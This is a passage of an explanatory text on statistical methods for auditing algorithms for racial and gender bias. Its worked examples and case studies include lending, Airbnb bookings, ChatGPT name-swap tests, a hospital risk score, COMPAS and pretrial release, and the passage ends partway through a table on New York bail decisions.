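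Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race. They inferred race from the applicant's census tract alone, a small area defined for the census, because the public data omit surnames. Assigning people to groups exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The Black applicants the method could identify lived in mostly Black tracts, where approval rates were lower than for Black applicants elsewhere. Weighting understated the same gaps because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

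Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants that the method left out from 6.5% to 63%, and made the exaggeration worse. But Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other. The truth lay between the two estimates for these gaps, but that is not always the case. In the second row of the table, both estimates are too high.

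### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues proved that collecting more records of the same kind does not solve the problem. An analyst can learn how many people in an area the lender approved and how many people there belong to each group, but not how many of the approved people belong to each group.

Suppose an area has 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and the lender approves 70 of the 100. At least 10 of the successful applicants must come from group B, because group A has only 60 members, and at most 40 can. In general,

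max(0, P(approved) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(approved and B) ≤ min(P(approved), P(B)).

Suppose 60 people from group A and 40 from group B applied, and 70 were approved, but the records do not show which group each applicant belonged to. If 10 of those approved came from group B, the approval rates were 100% for A and 25% for B, a gap of 75 percentage points in favour of A. If 40 did, the rates were 50% for A and 100% for B, a gap of 50 points in favour of B. The records are consistent with both gaps and with others in between.

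Kallus and colleagues combine these limits across all areas to find the full range of possible disparities. The range shrinks to a single number if the area perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, as in the first row of the earlier table. Otherwise, a single number requires an assumption, usually that people from different groups fare equally if they share an area and surname, which is often what is in dispute.

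In a test on about 15,000 mortgage applications, with county and income as the clues, every range contained the true gap, but none ruled out a gap of zero. Surnames might have narrowed the ranges. Better clues helped in a second test, on an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers used genetic variants that are strongly related to both ancestry and dosage, and could tell that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend it to Asian patients than to others.

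These ranges are wide because they allow for some far-fetched possibilities. For instance, an analyst may reasonably assume that the racial make-up of approved applicants changes only gradually with income. That assumption narrowed the range enough to suggest that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. A regulator willing to defend such an assumption can draw a stronger conclusion than the raw range supports, but should state the assumption openly.

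### Perceived race on Airbnb

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, found BISG too inaccurate for its purposes. Black travellers had used the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts turning them away. In 2020 the company launched Project Lighthouse, which it developed with the racial justice organisation Color Of Change, to measure the problem. The project measures race as other people perceive it, because a host who discriminates acts on that perception.

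*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb compares acceptance rates for guests of different races. Airbnb first counts how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then averages similar counts and removes unusual ones until every guest has the same figures as several others. An outside research partner receives the guests' first names and profile photos in a file that Airbnb can no longer decrypt. People at the partner, not facial recognition software, judge each guest's race. The partner returns these judgements with random ID numbers, which Airbnb uses to match the judgements to the counts.

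If all the guests with the same figures have the same perceived race, anyone who knew a guest's booking history could look up that guest's perceived race. Airbnb therefore also changes one of the entries at random. In simulations where each guest shared figures with at least four or nine others, these protections raised the smallest effect that an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20%, which a larger sample can offset.

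Airbnb published its first results in 2022, from a random sample of 750,000 US booking requests made in 2021. Guests perceived as Black managed to book the place they had chosen 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. The ratio of these rates is 0.97, so the four-fifths rule would not have flagged the difference.

To reduce the gap, Airbnb has since 2018 shown hosts a guest's photo only after they accept the booking. The company estimates that this closed about a fifth of the gap at the time. Hosts could still react to first names, but the remaining gap may have had other causes too. Guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews, and guests without reviews were less likely to succeed in booking. Some hosts also restricted Instant Book, which confirms a booking without the host's approval, to guests with a spotless record.

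In November 2022 Airbnb relaxed the conditions for Instant Book, a change it expected to make at least 5 million more people eligible. It also made it easier for people to get reviews for stays a companion had booked, and displayed pending requests more prominently so that hosts would leave fewer unanswered.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that by 2023 the success rates had risen to 94.8% for guests perceived as Black and 96.2% for those perceived as White. The gap had narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. In 2021, guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking 8.6% of the time and guests perceived as White 5.9%, so guests perceived as Black were 46% more likely to fail. In 2023 the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, and guests perceived as Black were still 37% more likely to fail.

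The company's two reports also give different success rates for Latino guests in 2021, 94.4% in the first and apparently 93.4% in the second. The lower figure is probably correct, because both reports describe the gap between White and Black guests as the widest, and at 94.4% the gap between Latino and Black guests would have been wider.

These figures all come from Airbnb, and comparing two years cannot show how much its changes helped. Success rates rose for every group, and travel was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, so the mix of guests, hosts and trips may have changed. The booking rate also depends on both hosts' decisions and the software that determines who can use Instant Book. An experiment could separate these influences. If Airbnb gave a new feature to a random half of hosts and the gap shrank more in that half, the feature would be the likely reason. Basu and colleagues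 designed the system with such experiments in mind, but the 2024 update gives no experimental results for the later changes.

### The same request under different names

A company can also test how its system responds to a name without working out which group any real user belongs to. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers to them as if the user had a different name, such as Ashley or Anthony. Their private data were 1.1 million English messages that subscribers had sent up to January 2024.

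Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced which. It classified whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. Chatbots vary their answers even for the same user, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. If ChatGPT suggested engineering projects half the time and education projects half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs would have engineering for the man and education for the woman, and another quarter would have the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which leaves zero in this example.

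On a random sample of messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models tested. As with the hiring data, the average hid differences between tasks. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy, by gender or race. They also tested versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The bias in those versions was roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

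The findings on race are less reliable than those on gender. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, but for comparisons between Hispanic and White names the correlation was only 0.34. All six models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

This kind of test changes only the name, so it isolates the name's effect, which a comparison of real users could not do. But it cannot show whether women and men get equally useful answers in practice, because they may phrase their questions differently or ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bias that arises this way. The test also covers only the first message of a conversation, because a different first answer could have led the user to write something else next.

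### Linking records without revealing them

An accurate comparison of how real people are treated requires someone to know which group each person belongs to, but that does not have to be the operator. An examination of fraud checks on Dutch student finance used aggregate national statistics on students' migration background, which let investigators compare groups without learning any individual student's background. However, investigators can only use the breakdowns they receive. A table of migration background by age, for example, cannot show whether a disparity is confined to one type of course.

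Multi-party computation is more flexible. It uses cryptography to let organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps by sex and race across employers. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a version designed for monitoring hiring systems.

In their design, applicants who have learned the outcome of their application can tell an independent third party which group they belong to. The employer doesn't ask them directly because they might feel unable to refuse. The third party converts the answer into a number and adds a random number to it. It sends the sum to the employer, keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original answer. The records for three applicants might be as follows, where 1 means that a person belongs to the group and 0 means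 that they don't.

| | Answer (deleted) | Employer's number | Third party's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 58 | −57 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 89 | −88 |
| Total | 2 | 159 | −157 |

Neither organisation can work out an applicant's answer from its own column. But if they share their totals, they can subtract one from the other to get the number of group members, 159 − 157 = 2. To count how many of those members got the job, the two computers combine the hidden answers with the employer's decisions, keeping every intermediate result split in the same way. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

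The researchers tried the method on 1.78 million applications to a large European job platform from the first half of 2024, and the whole process took about 46 minutes. This is good evidence that the calculation is practical at scale. The trial was limited in other respects, because the platform itself acted as the third party and used only age and gender, which it already held. The trial did not test whether applicants would trust an outside body with their ethnicity or religion.

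The privacy guarantee also depends on the employer and the third party not pooling their numbers. Even if they don't, a published result can reveal one person's outcome. For example, if only one applicant belongs to a group and the group's hiring rate is zero, anyone who knows that person applied can infer that they were rejected.

The method also does not help with people who choose not to answer. Their absence can distort the rates here, as it could in the pymetrics data. He and colleagues suggest statistical corrections, but these depend on assumptions about who does not answer.

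## What do later outcomes reveal about a biased score?

The hiring studies could not show whether a gap in selection rates was justified, because their records stopped before anyone started work. Some systems also record later outcomes, so an analyst can check whether a score is calibrated, meaning that the same score corresponds to the same outcome in every group.

### The calibration check

Suppose a hospital's software predicts each patient's chance of an emergency admission in the coming year. A year later, an analyst sorts the patients into bands by score and works out what share of each group in each band had an emergency admission. With 10,000 patients in each group, the results might look like this.

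| Predicted chance | Group A patients | Group A admitted | Group B patients | Group B admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6,000 | 5% | 3,000 | 5% |
| 10–30% | 3,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 20% |
| Above 30% | 1,000 | 40% | 3,000 | 50% |

In the lower two bands, the score means the same thing for both groups. In the top band, group B's patients did worse than group A's, so the software may be underestimating their risk. The z-test for selection rates gives about 5.5 here, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Group B also had a higher overall admission rate, 24.5% against 13%, but that doesn't count against the score because it had already rated more of group B as high-risk.

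In symbols, let R be the score, Y the outcome and E an average. The score is calibrated for the two groups if, for every value r,

E[Y | R = r, group A] = E[Y | R = r, group B].

The bands need to be narrow. If group B's scores cluster near the top of an "above 30%" band, its patients should have more admissions even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Splitting the band would show whether this explains the difference in admissions, but each comparison would then include fewer patients.

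The check also needs outcomes for people who received the extra help or loan and for people who didn't. Hospitals usually have both, because they record a patient's illnesses whether or not the patient got extra help. A lender, however, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even in a hospital, the help may change the outcome. If extra nursing prevents admissions, the patients who received it will look healthier than the software predicted.

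### A health score that predicted spending

The best-known calibration check of this kind examined a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital.

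The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as White.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
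|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Annual medical costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual medical costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, including more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score. Yet Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs. An auditor would therefore have found the bias by checking the score against illness, but missed it by checking only against spending.

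The reason is that the manufacturer had trained the software to predict spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, and to evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors treat them differently. The software did not use race as an input, but because it predicted costs accurately, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

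To measure how many Black patients the score had passed over, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but it relied on patients' health in the year the score was meant to predict. No software could have known that in advance, so a better score could not be expected to reach 46.5%.

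The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training their own models, using the same method for each and changing only the quantity to predict.

| Predicted quantity | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
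| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models identify high-cost and sick patients reasonably well, so a developer could defend any of them on accuracy. But predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the patients flagged.

Doctors could have corrected the score, since they made most of the enrolment decisions, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within those same score groups would have given 26.9%.

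The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried replacing cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the choice of what to predict caused most of the disparity. However, the test used past data, and in 2019 the improved version was still only planned for a future release, so the reduction does not show that any patient received different care.

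The study prompted work on other health scores. The research team offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove bias from their own scores, according to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of algorithms based on race and ethnicity. Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a poorly chosen outcome earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which compares candidate outcomes using a small sample. In a test on the same three outcomes, it needed data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased one.

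### Checking a score against the record that shaped it

Medical spending was a proxy label for health need. If a developer trains a score on a flawed record and an auditor checks the score against the same record, the score will pass, and better training will make it pass by a wider margin. In the formula Kleinberg and colleagues use to decompose a gap, the disparity appears in the term D(g) − D(f), the difference between the recorded outcome (g) and the true one (f). A calibration check that uses only g cannot detect it.

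The health study avoided this problem because the hospital also had records of illness, which did not depend on spending. Many organisations have no such second record. Hiring software may be trained on supervisors' ratings, and policing software on recorded crime. In both cases, the obvious record to check the software against is the one that may be biased.

The second record doesn't have to be perfect either. A chronic condition appears in the files only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). If more of their illness went undiagnosed, the true gap was wider than 26.3%.

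The programme's purpose also affects whether spending was the wrong thing to predict. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients could say the score worked. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cutting costs was part of the aim, and call the manufacturer's choice reasonable on that basis. But they cite evidence that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. If so, illness or avoidable costs would have been a better target.

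### Becker's outcome test

Often there is no score to check, because a loan officer or police officer decides by judgement or a vendor keeps its scores secret. Gary Becker, the economist who wrote *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), proposed looking at how the accepted people turned out. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) restate his argument using lending as the example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. If a lender treats everyone alike, minority borrowers should repay as often as White borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If they repay more often, the lender may have approved only exceptionally safe minority applicants. This comparison, called the outcome test, needs no data on applicants' income or credit history, which makes it attractive to outside investigators.

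The test can find discrimination where there is none. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, whatever their group. Half of group A's approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk. In group B, 80% have a 2% risk and 20% have an 8% risk. The average default rates are

Group A: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%

Group B: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%.

Group B's borrowers default less, so the outcome test suggests that the lender held them to a higher standard, even though it used the same cutoff for both groups. A group's average default rate is again a poor guide to its borderline applicants, who are the ones a double standard would affect. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

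It can even reverse the test's result. Suppose the lender now favours group B and accepts its applicants with a risk of up to 15%. Of the approved borrowers in group B, 80% might have a 2% risk, 15% an 8% risk and 5% a 12% risk, for an average of 3.4%. That is still lower than group A's 5%, so the test would indicate bias against group B even though the lender favours it.

Simoiu and colleagues examined 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, counting a search as successful if it found drugs, weapons or other contraband. They concluded that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory. Their alternative directly estimates the bar for each group and the spread of risk within the group. But the data alone cannot determine both, so the answer depends partly on the shape the analyst assumes for the spread.

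An auditor who has the scores can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing patients at the cut-off. The comparison of 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions did this, so it directly measured how ill a patient of each race had to be for automatic selection.

### Combining acceptance and success rates

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a stricter version of Becker's outcome test, which indicates discrimination against a group only if that group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate among those accepted. In the paper's example, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 71% of one group's borrowers repay, compared with 64% of the other's. The outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the first group. But that group also gets loans more often, so the stricter test is inconclusive.

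The proof assumes that one group is consistently safer, meaning that group B's share of the applicants with a given chance of repaying either keeps rising or keeps falling as that chance rises. If the lender does not hold group B to a higher bar, one of the two signs of discrimination will be missing. When B is the safer group, the lender will accept its members at least as often as group A's. When B is the riskier group, its accepted members will repay no more often than group A's. The two signs can therefore appear together only if group B faces a higher bar.

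The earlier example with 100 loan applicants from each group showed both signs, since the lender approved group B less often and group B's borrowers repaid slightly more often. Together, these are better evidence than the repayment rates alone that the lender set a higher bar for group B, though with only 30 borrowers in group B and 45 in group A, the difference in repayment could easily be luck.

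When the assumption fails, the two signs can mislead even if they agree. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which police searches produce identical records.

| | Search rate | Searches that find contraband | Suspicion needed for a search, situation 1 | Suspicion needed for a search, situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red drivers | 71% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Blue drivers | 64% | 44% | 35% | 25% |

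In both situations, police search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, which looks like discrimination against red drivers. That conclusion is correct in situation 1. In situation 2, police search blue drivers on weaker suspicion, but the blue group contains more drivers who are clearly innocent and more who are clearly guilty, which distorts both the search rate and the rate at which searches find contraband. Simoiu and colleagues thought this could easily happen. For example, innocent people who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from guilty people.

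Gaebler and Goel are more optimistic. They estimated risks in data on online lending, law school applicants, COMPAS scores and police stops, and found that their assumption held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was almost always correct when it gave an answer. The check was limited because the lending data showed repayment only for people who had received loans, and the researchers lacked some of the information the decision-makers had.

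Gaebler and Goel then applied their test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32, with few clear results in the other direction. The ordinary outcome test implied that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research. Their test shows the direction of the bias but not its size, so an agency whose standards differ slightly between groups can get the same result as one whose standards differ greatly.

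### Two verdicts on COMPAS

The calibration check and the comparison of error rates can lead to opposite conclusions about the same score, as they did for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed data ProPublica published on 6,150 Black and White defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as high risk.

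A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive is someone the tool flagged who did not reoffend within two years. For that person, the error resembles a false negative in lending, where a good borrower doesn't get a loan. The first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives the error rates. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
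|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those who did not reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, among those who reoffended) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | about 62% | about 59% |

ProPublica relied on the middle two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the score's developer, cited the last row to argue that people labelled high-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups, a property called predictive parity. Flores and two co-authors, who also criticised ProPublica, showed that the scores were calibrated too.

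Chouldechova proved that the two findings are connected. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that 60% of flagged people reoffend and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 30%. For the first group,

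FPR = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 = 40%.

For the second,

FPR = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 = about 17%.

Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If 500 of the 1,000 people in the first group reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so its false alarm rate is 40%. If 300 of the 1,000 people in the second group reoffend, the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not. The false alarm rate is then only about 17%, because there are fewer false alarms among a larger number of people who do not reoffend.

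If base rates differ, a tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. A more accurate tool would reduce this conflict. If 90% of flagged people reoffended and the false negative rate were 10% in both groups, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 4%, although the higher rate would still be 2.3 times the lower.

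Defenders of COMPAS can argue that removing the disparity in error rates would create another. If the tool made errors at the same rates for Black defendants as it does for White defendants, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants. A judge would then have reason to treat a high-risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. If the tool instead matched only the false positive rates, and 59% of flagged defendants in each group reoffended, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%.

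ProPublica's critics also objected that a cut-off of 4 was too low and 7 would be more suitable. Chouldechova found a considerable imbalance at 7 as well. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after accounting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

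Critics of the tool can reply that an unavoidable disparity still does harm. If a court gave 12 months to everyone the tool flagged and 6 months to everyone else, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve, on average, 6 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 1.3 months, more than White defendants who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova's equation proves that the error rates must differ, but it does not show that a court should act on the scores, and a court could avoid this harm by not tying sentences to them. The harm also depends on how the scores are used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support, in which case a false positive may be a benefit.

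Both sides also relied on recorded reoffending, which is another proxy label. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so the records probably miss many people who reoffended. Suppose the records show that 40 of 100 people in each group reoffended at one score. If the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, the true numbers are 50 and 80, and the score looks calibrated but is badly miscalibrated. Nobody can tell from these records how fair COMPAS was by either measure without knowing how likely reoffenders in each group were to be caught.

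### The same conflict in credit scores

A more recent and much larger study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025), linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. It examined VantageScore 4.0, a credit score produced by the three main US credit bureaus, and counted someone as delinquent if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt.

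Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people became delinquent within four years, compared with 47% of White people. By the calibration measure, Black borrowers' scores were too high. But among people who did not become delinquent in those four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than White people's, so by the other measure their scores were too low. The pattern was the same for parental income. People from the poorest fifth of families were more likely to fall behind than people from the richest fifth with the same score, but among those who kept up their payments, people from the poorest fifth had scores about 76 points lower.

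COMPAS roughly satisfied one of the two measures, but this score failed both, in opposite directions. Bakker and colleagues infer that predicting delinquency better would widen the racial gap in scores. They conclude that both biases can disappear only if the differences in repayment disappear. More than a decade of income data explained just 30% of the racial gap in repayment, and data on people who moved between counties as children suggested that where people grow up affects how reliably they repay.

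Horwich (2026) notes in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that the company behind VantageScore has reported finding no statistical bias against protected groups. But the company inferred ethnicity from ZIP codes, and Bakker and colleagues found that measuring race by area makes racial gaps in credit scores look smaller than they are. The company's method could also have hidden differences in repayment.

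## What can be learned when rejected people have no outcome?

Lenders, employers and courts usually have no outcomes for the people they turn down, unlike the hospital in the health-score study. A defendant held in jail, for example, cannot miss a court date. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, the records show a decision-maker's mistaken acceptances but not the mistaken rejections, and complaints of bias are often about those rejections.

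### Filling the gap by reweighting

The usual remedy is to use the outcomes of accepted people to estimate those of similar people who were rejected. Suppose a lender's database shows only whether each applicant has a steady job.

| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Weight of each borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 100 | 80 | 72 | 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 |
| No steady job | 100 | 20 | 12 | 100 ÷ 20 = 5 |

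Among the 100 borrowers, 84 repaid. With the weights, the estimate for all 200 applicants is (72 × 1.25 + 12 × 5) ÷ 200, or 75%. In general, the estimated success rate is

Σ (yᵢ ÷ eᵢ) ÷ n,

where the sum runs over accepted people, yᵢ is 1 if person i succeeded and 0 if not, eᵢ is the chance of acceptance for someone with that person's records, and n is the number of applicants.

This works only if accepted and rejected people with the same records would have done equally well. Perhaps the loan officer approved those 20 people without steady jobs because their bank statements showed savings, which nobody entered in the database. If only 20 of the other 80 would have repaid, the true rate for all applicants is 61%, not 75%. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The mistake can also distort a comparison between groups, for example if officers ask one group for bank statements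 more often than they ask the other.

Reweighting also fails if a decision-maker never accepts a certain kind of person, because the weight would be one divided by zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this is common, since the easiest cases are the ones experts always reject. The study used data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The county learns whether a child later went into care only if staff investigated the call. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained on investigated calls predicted poorly for calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed, and a test on investigated calls alone could not reveal this.

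Their remedy is to treat a case as low-risk if staff would almost certainly have dismissed it. It made little difference on the county's real data, which contained few such cases. The remedy is reasonable if staff agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, it would build that prejudice into the model.

### What the records show without assumptions

An analyst who doesn't want to guess how rejected people would have done can calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. For example, a lender accepts 120 of the 200 applicants in group A, and 90 of those accepted succeed. If all 80 rejected applicants would have failed, the success rate for the whole group is 90 ÷ 200, or 45%. If all of them would have succeeded, it is 170 ÷ 200, or 85%. Based on the records alone, the rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

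| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted | 120 | 80 |
| Accepted and succeeded | 90 | 64 |
| Success rate among those accepted | 75% | 80% |
| Possible success rate among all applicants | 45–85% | 32–92% |
| Possible false negative rate | 0–47% | 0–65% |

The width of each success-rate range equals the share of the group that the lender rejected, which is 40 points for A and 60 for B. The range for the difference between the groups is as wide as the two combined. Group A's success rate could be anywhere from 47 points lower than group B's to 53 points higher, so the records cannot show which group has more creditworthy applicants. They also cannot show which group has the higher false negative rate. A sample 100 times larger would give the same ranges.

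Assuming that rejected applicants would have done no better than accepted ones narrows the ranges to 45–75% and 32–80%. They still overlap, and the assumption implies that the lender has some skill at choosing applicants, which may be part of the dispute.

The ranges are more useful when a decision-maker rejects few people. If the lender had accepted 190 of 200 applicants in each group, and 171 in group A and 133 in group B had succeeded, group A's success rate among all applicants would be at least 14 percentage points higher than group B's, whatever the 20 rejected people would have done.

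However, a regulator may not need to know these rates to find out whether another rule would be better. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove that incomplete records are sometimes enough. They first assume that the current rule would have been right about every person whose outcome is missing. If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups, and does not widen the gap in selection rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

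Suppose software recommends refusing everyone with a short credit history, and two equally large groups each contain 100 such people. In each group, loan officers overrode the software for 60 of the 100, and 55 of those 60 repaid. Refusing all 100 would have been wrong in at least 55 cases. Approving all 100 would have been wrong in at most 45 cases, counting the 5 known defaults and the 40 people with no outcome. Approving them all would therefore have produced at least 10 fewer errors in each group than refusing them all, and it would have raised both groups' approval rates equally.

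The method needs many overrides. In this example, approving everyone could not have passed the test unless officers had approved more than half of the people the software would refuse. The current rule may still be poor even if no alternative passes the test. The method also treats refusing a good borrower and making a bad loan as equally serious mistakes, which few lenders or applicants would accept. Liu and colleagues offer single estimates instead of ranges, but these assume, as reweighting does, that the records explain who has an outcome. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real records.

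### Judges who differ in leniency

Court scheduling sometimes produces better evidence by accident. In New York City, a rotating calendar determines which judge decides whether to release a defendant, and some judges release many more people than others. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used these differences to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

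Suppose four judges release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 22%, 25%, 28% and 31% of the people they release commit misconduct. The court calendar gives each judge a similar mix of defendants, so the higher misconduct rates come from more lenient judges releasing riskier people. A straight line through the four points reaches 34% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants. A judge who released everyone would not be choosing whom to release, so anything judges notice that the records omit would no longer matter.

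Arnold and colleagues did this separately for Black and White defendants, using 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. They examined an algorithm of their own, not one that New York used. They trained it on released defendants, without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and set it to recommend release for 73% of people, the same share that judges released. They repeated the extrapolation to estimate how many defendants would both be recommended for release and commit misconduct. The last two rows of the table follow from their estimates.

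| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release recommended, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release recommended, among those who would not | about 85% | about 83% |

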